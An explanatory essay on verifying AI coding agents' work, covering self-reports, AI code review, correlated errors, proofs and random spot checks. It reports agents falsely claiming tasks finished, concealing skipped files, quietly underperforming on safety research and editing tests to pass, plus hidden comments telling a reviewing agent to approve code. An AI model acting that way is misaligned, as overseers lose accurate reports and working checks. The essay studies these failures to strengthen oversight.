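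Training may explain some of this. If grading relies only on a confident summary, a model can earn the same reward for claiming to have finished as for finishing, with much less work. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

A report that makes no false claims can still leave out something important. For example, OpenAI found in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research tasks without reporting it.

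### Whether newer models report more honestly

Anthropic's tests suggest that newer models are much more honest about obvious failures. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, describes a test in which Anthropic gave newer models the log of a coding job that went wrong and asked them to summarise the work. Some tests may have failed, for example, or a requested feature may be missing. Anthropic chose logs in which an earlier model had misled the user.

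Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problem more than half the time. Digital Applied (2026), which analysed the card, gives the rate as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for the new model. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8, so the improvement has not been continuous. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task, but more likely than recent models to state a seemingly harmless falsehood when instructed to.

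Smyth and colleagues, however, found that more capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about as likely as weaker ones to conceal that a review was incomplete. OpenAI had tried to correct o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models still concealed the omission in 94% of the reviews they left incomplete.

Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems developers had with agents. This share could grow even if agents' reports were becoming more accurate, as long as other problems were declining faster.

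The tests also measure different things. Anthropic calls its tests "toy" evaluations. They use short logs that contain an obvious failure and end with a direct request for a summary. An agent reporting on a review of dozens of files has to recognise that it skipped some of them. Newer models may well have become better at reporting an obvious failure without becoming much better at describing the limits of their work on a long job.

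Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 by its own staff and found 16 (1.8%) in which the model had reported work as done or verified when it was not. In one, the model told a user that a revised reporting tool was "verified end-to-end" when it had checked the code but not run it. The user ran the tool immediately and it failed.

This 1.8% is not comparable with the 37% that Yang and colleagues found. Anthropic used Claude to search for clear mistakes that a competent employee would not make, whereas Yang and colleagues checked every claim against the log and counted any that went beyond it. The 1.8% is a better guide to how often a report contains an embarrassing falsehood, and the 37% to how often a principal would be wrong to take every sentence literally.

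### What a principal can still use

Claims that the principal can check quickly are still valuable, because they show him what to check. If the agent reports that all the tests pass, he can run them with one command. If it reports that the new version is live, he can look up which version is running. Suppose a fifth of such claims are false, believing a false one wastes an hour, and a check takes two minutes. He then loses an average of 12 minutes on each claim he believes without checking, so the check is well worth making.

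Tests need to be run on the finished version. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Anthropic describes a similar case in which Claude said that night's run had verified a pull request, although the code had changed since the run. A principal can ask the agent for the exact command, the output and the version it tested, and can then rerun the command.

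A successful check supports only the claim that the principal checked. In the case of the misplaced upload, anyone who reran the 225 tests would still have seen them pass. A check isn't reliable just because the agent proposed it, since an agent can choose a test that its work is sure to pass. Claims that take a lot of work to check deserve less weight, such as a claim that the code has no security holes or that a change doubled a program's speed under real load. When Qi and colleagues re-ran merged speed-ups, many fell short of the agents' claims.

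Admissions of failure are more believable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* compared the final reports with the logs and found nine that the logs contradicted, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because by the earlier formula for clean records, the error rate for such reports could still be as high as 13%.

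Spence's condition helps explain the difference. If training and users both reward a report of success, an agent has a reason to claim success whether or not it has finished, but much less reason to report a failure that did not happen.

When an agent reports no gaps in its work, that is only weak evidence that the work is complete. In the file reviews, agents did not report most gaps. Even if no agent that opened every file had reported a gap, a report with no admitted gaps would have raised the probability of a complete review only from 32% to 37%.

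An agent may also admit a problem only after making a more impressive claim. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, OpenAI's agent Codex opened one message by saying it had implemented both requested functions, then mentioned that its own tests had failed because a package was missing. A principal who read only the opening would have thought the job was done.

In other cases, the agent discloses an error but makes it sound minor. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to add a median to a script that analysed users' ages. Two of the 42 records had no age, and the script counted those people as zero years old. Mythos 5 mentioned this and noted that it skewed the results, but called it a "convention" and used it for the median too. Opus 4.8 fixed the error and explained what it had changed. A reader in a hurry could mistake Mythos 5's report for a minor note on method, although both averages were wrong.

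Principals can also get more admissions by asking for them. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude models could come across leaked answers while they worked. When asked directly afterwards whether they had seen any, they admitted it in the vast majority of cases. But their reports were less likely to mention that they had used the answers if the instructions had described this as cheating, so a neutral question such as "Which parts did you not test?" may work better than an accusation. Even when explicitly instructed to report any leaked answers it saw, Mythos 5 failed to do so about a quarter of the time.

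## Second opinions and spot checks

A principal who does not read an agent's code can rely on someone else to read it, and the cheapest reader is usually another AI. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched a beta version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests, in November 2026. A principal can therefore get both the author and the reviewer from one vendor.

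In the same survey, 74% said a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This protects them against false alarms, but not against defects the tool fails to flag. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, so most cannot tell how much their reviewers miss.

### When two reviewers miss the same defects

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If they tend to overlook the same things, the share is larger:

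both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of defects that each reviewer misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With *p*₁ = *p*₂ = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so the pair misses 12% of defects, three times the 4% that independent reviewers would miss.

The overlap limits how much a second approval should raise a principal's confidence. Suppose he is 70% confident that a change is sound, and each reviewer approves all sound changes and 20% of unsound ones. One approval raises his confidence to 92%. A second raises it to 98% if the reviewers' errors are independent, but only to 95% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

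Using a reviewer from a different vendor may do little to prevent both models from missing the same error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this by having 15 models judge whether statements were true. In one analysis, which read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in a second analysis it rose slightly.

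The small gain follows from the formula. If two reviewers each miss 20% of defects, reducing the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of defects both miss from about 10% to 8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using reviewers who each miss 15% lowers that share to about 7%. A principal may therefore gain more by choosing better reviewers than by choosing less similar ones.

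### Independent programmers with the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently, which many engineers assumed they would.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more inputs.

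Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They failed together on 1,255. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them too. By chance alone, that pair would be expected to share less than one failure.

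Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which it could do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch most individual slips but miss the misconceptions that programmers share. If so, a reviewer of code that has passed its tests mostly faces mistakes he is likely to make himself.

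The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume the versions fail independently. They did not conclude that multiple versions are useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They collected 48 programs that had passed the 200 tests, written in three programming languages by five agent systems running various models. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against about 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake. When the specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs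 by several vendors' models.

Letting three programs vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. One very bad program accounted for 56% of all the failures, and much of the gain came from the other two programs in a group outvoting it. Voting didn't help when two of the three had made the same mistake.

### How well AI models review code

A model that reviews its own code may miss the same problems it missed when writing it, and may also rate the work too highly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate code patches in the same conversation where they had just written them, and again in a new conversation. In the new conversation, a working patch got a higher rating than a broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to about 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply, mostly because it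 overrated its broken patches. In another test, some patches contained security risks that the model had added because of instructions hidden in the code. The bias made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch.

The principal can easily fix this by starting a new conversation for the review. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) also found that models asked whether they had written a piece of code did little better than guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 did prefer its own solutions, but the preference disappeared when the researchers removed comments and standardised the style. A principal who worries about this favouritism can do the same before asking for a review.

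A new conversation does not give the model knowledge it lacks, but another model might find more. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then review them and rewrite them if necessary, without running the code.

| Author | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
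|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's reviews greatly improved GPT-5.5's solutions, but GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's worse, breaking 13 that had worked and repairing only 3. GPT-5.5's drafts reviewed by Claude cost twice as much per task as Claude's work alone and were correct slightly less often. On these problems, a principal would have done best to have the better model write the code without a review.

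In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, a third of which were code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. When the model that had written the work reviewed it twice, in new conversations, it found 42.7% of the errors. Having a different model do one of the two reviews raised the figure to 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. This mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so that model may have helped because it was more capable, not because it was different. Song also could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

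Adding many more reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because their errors can be correlated. On a language task unrelated to code, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. By the formula used earlier for lines in the same repository, the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. Using more capable models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

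An AI reviewer can nevertheless be very good on simple code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs and approved none of the 157 with bugs and 117 of the 143 correct ones. Even if its true rate of approving bad programs were 2.4%, the top of the study's margin of error, its approval would still have a likelihood ratio of 34. But these were small functions with a clear description of what they should do, so a principal who wants the same confidence in a payment system has to find out how well the reviewer does on payment systems.

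An AI reviewer can also be manipulated by the text it reads. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspectors, but acknowledges that someone who submits code could hide an instruction in a comment telling the reviewing agent to approve it. A principal whose project accepts code from strangers therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

### StrongDM's software factory

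StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to a business's systems, went further than most in replacing human review. In July 2025 it set up a three-person team to build what it calls a software factory. Two of the team's rules, described in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), forbid people to write or review code, so people write the specifications and agents do the rest.

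The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. An agent that can see a test may pass it without doing the job, by writing code that always returns "true" or by changing the test to match its code. The team therefore wrote scenarios that described how a customer would use the product from start to finish. They often stored these where the coding agents could not see them, much as researchers who train AI models hold back some data to check whether a model has learned anything general. An AI judge estimated the share of runs through these scenarios that would satisfy a user.

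StrongDM's product works with other companies' services, which limit how often customers can use them and are risky to test failures on. The team had agents build working imitations of six of these services, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive, and could then run thousands of scenarios an hour. Willison (2026), who visited the team, explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. The team also required the imitations to work with the programs developers normally use to connect to the real services.

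Passing the scenarios is better evidence when they are hidden, because the agent can't tailor its code to them. But they cover only what their writers thought of, and an imitation may differ from the real service in a way that matters. If the real service takes a minute to cancel a dismissed employee's access and the imitation does it instantly, a program that fails to block the employee during that minute will pass every scenario.

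Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that the method is circular because the same kind of technology writes the code and decides whether it works, so the writing agent and the testing agent may overlook the same fault. The article adds that customers have no standard for what satisfaction score is good enough, and that software contracts still disclaim liability in much the same words as they did when people read the code. It also predicts that people who stop reading code will lose the skills they would need when something fails.

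The charge of circularity applies more to the AI judge than to the rest of the system. The connecting programs come from outside StrongDM, so whether an imitation works with them doesn't depend on the judge's verdict. People also choose the scenarios. However, these checks provide little evidence about security, which is the main purpose of StrongDM's product and which ordinary user stories seldom test.

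StrongDM does not appear to have replied to the criticism or published figures on defects. The security company Delinea has since bought it, according to Security MEA's *Delinea Completes the Acquisition of StrongDM*. McCarthy now runs Diffusion, a company devoted to software factories, according to a conference profile on Sched. The sale is very weak evidence about the quality of code that came from one small team within StrongDM.

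Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) reports that a team of two merged 31 changes in April 2026 and 931 in November. The team made seven urgent repairs in August, two in October and one in November. It pays more for automatic checks than for AI. One urgent repair for 931 changes is a good result for visible quality, though the figure includes only defects that somebody noticed and thought urgent.

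### When other people's use is evidence

Instead of paying for a review, a principal may be reassured by the number of other people who use a product. How much he can infer from that number depends on whether they use the same code. Everyone who installs the same version of an open-source library runs identical code, so a fault that one user finds is in every user's copy. A coding agent writes different code for each customer, so its popularity is evidence about the agent, but nobody else has tried the particular change it wrote for him.

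Many companies can also adopt an agent even though few of them judged it independently. Imagine that companies decide one after another whether to adopt an agent that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each runs a short trial, which goes well 70% of the time if the agent is good and 30% if it is bad. Each company can see what the earlier ones decided, but not how their trials went. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company follows the result of its own trial.

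The first company adopts the agent only if its own trial goes well. The second company does the same, because a bad trial would cancel out the first company's good one, and in that case it follows its own trial. If both adopt, the third company can infer that both trials went well, which outweighs a bad trial of its own. It adopts the agent either way, so the fourth company learns nothing from its decision, and every later company is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade.

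A thousand adopters then provide no more evidence than the first two did. The likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, which raises the principal's confidence from 50% to 84%. If ten companies had instead published their trials and eight had gone well, the ratio would have been (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161, and his confidence would have been over 99%.

Wide use is stronger evidence of quality if the users tried the product themselves, could easily leave and have stayed. Download counts don't show any of this. Agents may make these counts even less informative. If an agent picks a library only because it saw the name often in training, the count goes up even though no one chose the library on its merits. Even independent users can report only what they notice.

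### Machine-checked proofs

One kind of second opinion doesn't require the principal to trust the author. A programmer or an agent can state a property of a program in mathematical language and write a proof that the program has it. Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input of a given kind. A proof checker, such as Lean, then checks whether each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Even a careless or dishonest agent can't get an invalid proof past a sound checker.

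Proofs that a program has a given property used to be rare because they took so much work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Agents make these proofs much easier to write. Trying to write one can also reveal bugs, because nobody can prove that a program has a property if a bug breaks it.

A proof establishes only the property it was written to prove, under the conditions it assumes. Suppose an agent proves that a library for reading image files cannot crash with a memory error, as long as the program runs one task at a time and the file is below a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger files or several tasks running at once, and it doesn't show that the library gives correct answers or that the principal's own program uses it safely.

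The statement may also be wrong. Suppose a principal wants a function that sorts a list of customers, and the agent proves that the function's output is always in alphabetical order. A function that always returns an empty list would satisfy this. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same customers as the input. OpenSSF's *Strigoi*, a page from the Open Source Security Foundation's certification scheme, warns that formal methods can fail if the specifications or assumptions are wrong. Proofs usually assume that the processor and other tools work as described.

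A proof therefore reduces how much somebody has to read, but not to zero. A qualified person can skip the code and the proof and study only the statement being proved and its assumptions, which may be far shorter than the program. For a property such as "this program never reads memory it shouldn't", the statement and assumptions can also be the same for many programs. Writing down everything that a good billing system should do is much harder.

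### Reading a random sample

A principal can also have a qualified person read a small part of the work. If that person reads *n* randomly chosen changes and finds no defect, the calculation is the same as for a clean track record. The difference is that reading can reveal hidden faults, which a quiet year of use usually doesn't. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of changes are defective, *n* has to satisfy:

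0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

So 59 changes without a defect are enough. If the reader misses a fifth of defects, a defect rate of 5% produces a finding in only 4% of the changes he reads:

0.96^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.96 ≈ 73.4

He then needs 74. The number hardly depends on the total amount of work, since it is 59 for a million changes, 57 for a thousand and 51 for 200. An organisation that merges a thousand changes a month can therefore learn a good deal by reading about 6% of them.

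The calculation holds only if the sample contains no defects. A principal who wants to tolerate one should plan from the start to read 93 changes. If he reads 59 and finds a defect, he can't dismiss it as bad luck.

The changes to review have to be chosen at random. If the reader picks the short ones, or the agent suggests which to look at, the result applies only to changes of that kind. The reader should also work without seeing the agent's report, because the report could lead him to look where the agent looked.

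The figure of one missed defect in five is a guess unless someone measures it. The principal can have an expert plant defects in copies of some changes, as Song did, and count how many the reader finds. This also works for AI reviewers. But planted defects may be easier to find than real ones, especially if the expert plants only mistakes he would recognise.

Random checks also deter human contractors from neglecting their work. The contractor in the earlier example had a 1% chance of being caught neglecting security, and a 22% chance would have deterred him. The chance would reach 22% if his client had someone read a random 27% of the jobs and that reader noticed four out of five cases of neglect. An agent has no future income to lose, so random checks don't deter it and only provide information about its work.

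### Testing the other signals

The same sample can show which indirect signals deserve trust. The principal records the signals for each change before anyone reads it and then compares them with what the reader finds. Suppose that a careful reader inspects 200 random changes and judges 150 sound and 50 unsound, with these invented results:

| Signal | Sound changes with the signal | Unsound changes with the signal | Likelihood ratio |
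|---|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | 147 of 150 | 30 of 50 | 1.6 |
| An AI reviewer approves | 135 of 150 | 10 of 50 | 4.5 |
| The agent reports no gaps | 141 of 150 | 45 of 50 | 1.04 |

This principal should give considerable weight to the reviewer's approval and almost none to the fact that the agent reported no gaps. The figures are rough because they include only 50 unsound changes. The reviewer's true approval rate for unsound changes could be anywhere from about 11% to 33%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2.7 to 8.

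The spot-check sample has to include changes the reviewer rejected. A principal who reads only approved changes learns how many of them are bad, but not whether the reviewer did better than random approval would have.

He can also check whether two signals fail together. If the tests and the reviewer made independent errors, about 6 of the 50 unsound changes would get past both. If 10 get past both, every unsound change the reviewer approved also passed the tests, so passing the tests adds almost no evidence beyond the reviewer's approval. Separate tallies for features, security and ease of change would show whether a signal that works for one kind of quality works for another. Security will usually need the largest sample, because serious holes are rarer than ordinary bugs.

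The results describe a particular agent, reviewer and kind of work, so the principal needs to keep sampling. Reading five random changes a week would give him a sample of about 60 in three months. He can temporarily read more after a new model arrives.

### One disastrous defect

An average defect rate reveals little about how severe the worst defect is. If one change in a thousand would let an attacker take over the system, a random sample of 59 changes has a 94% chance of missing it. The principal could correctly conclude from the sample that fewer than 5% of the changes are defective and still lose the company's data.

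Larger samples don't solve this for the most serious failures, for the same reason that long clean records don't. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that combining several separately written programs doesn't solve it either, because nobody can show by experiment that such rare failures are independent.

The principal can do better by always having the most dangerous changes reviewed. Harjot Gill of CodeRabbit told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules, database structure and the interfaces that other programs rely on should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote them. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, similarly recommends basing the agent's freedom on the change's risk, the evidence for it and the author's track record. This requires someone to recognise which changes are risky,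 but 68% of respondents to LeadDev's survey said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer attention.

A rule based on which files a change touches is safer than the agent's own description of the risk, because a computer can apply it and the agent can't avoid it by describing a change as low-risk. Suppose that 50 of a month's 1,000 changes touch sensitive files. An engineer can read all 50 and a random 59 of the rest, or 109 in total. A dangerous change that touches none of the sensitive files still has a 94% chance of escaping the sample.
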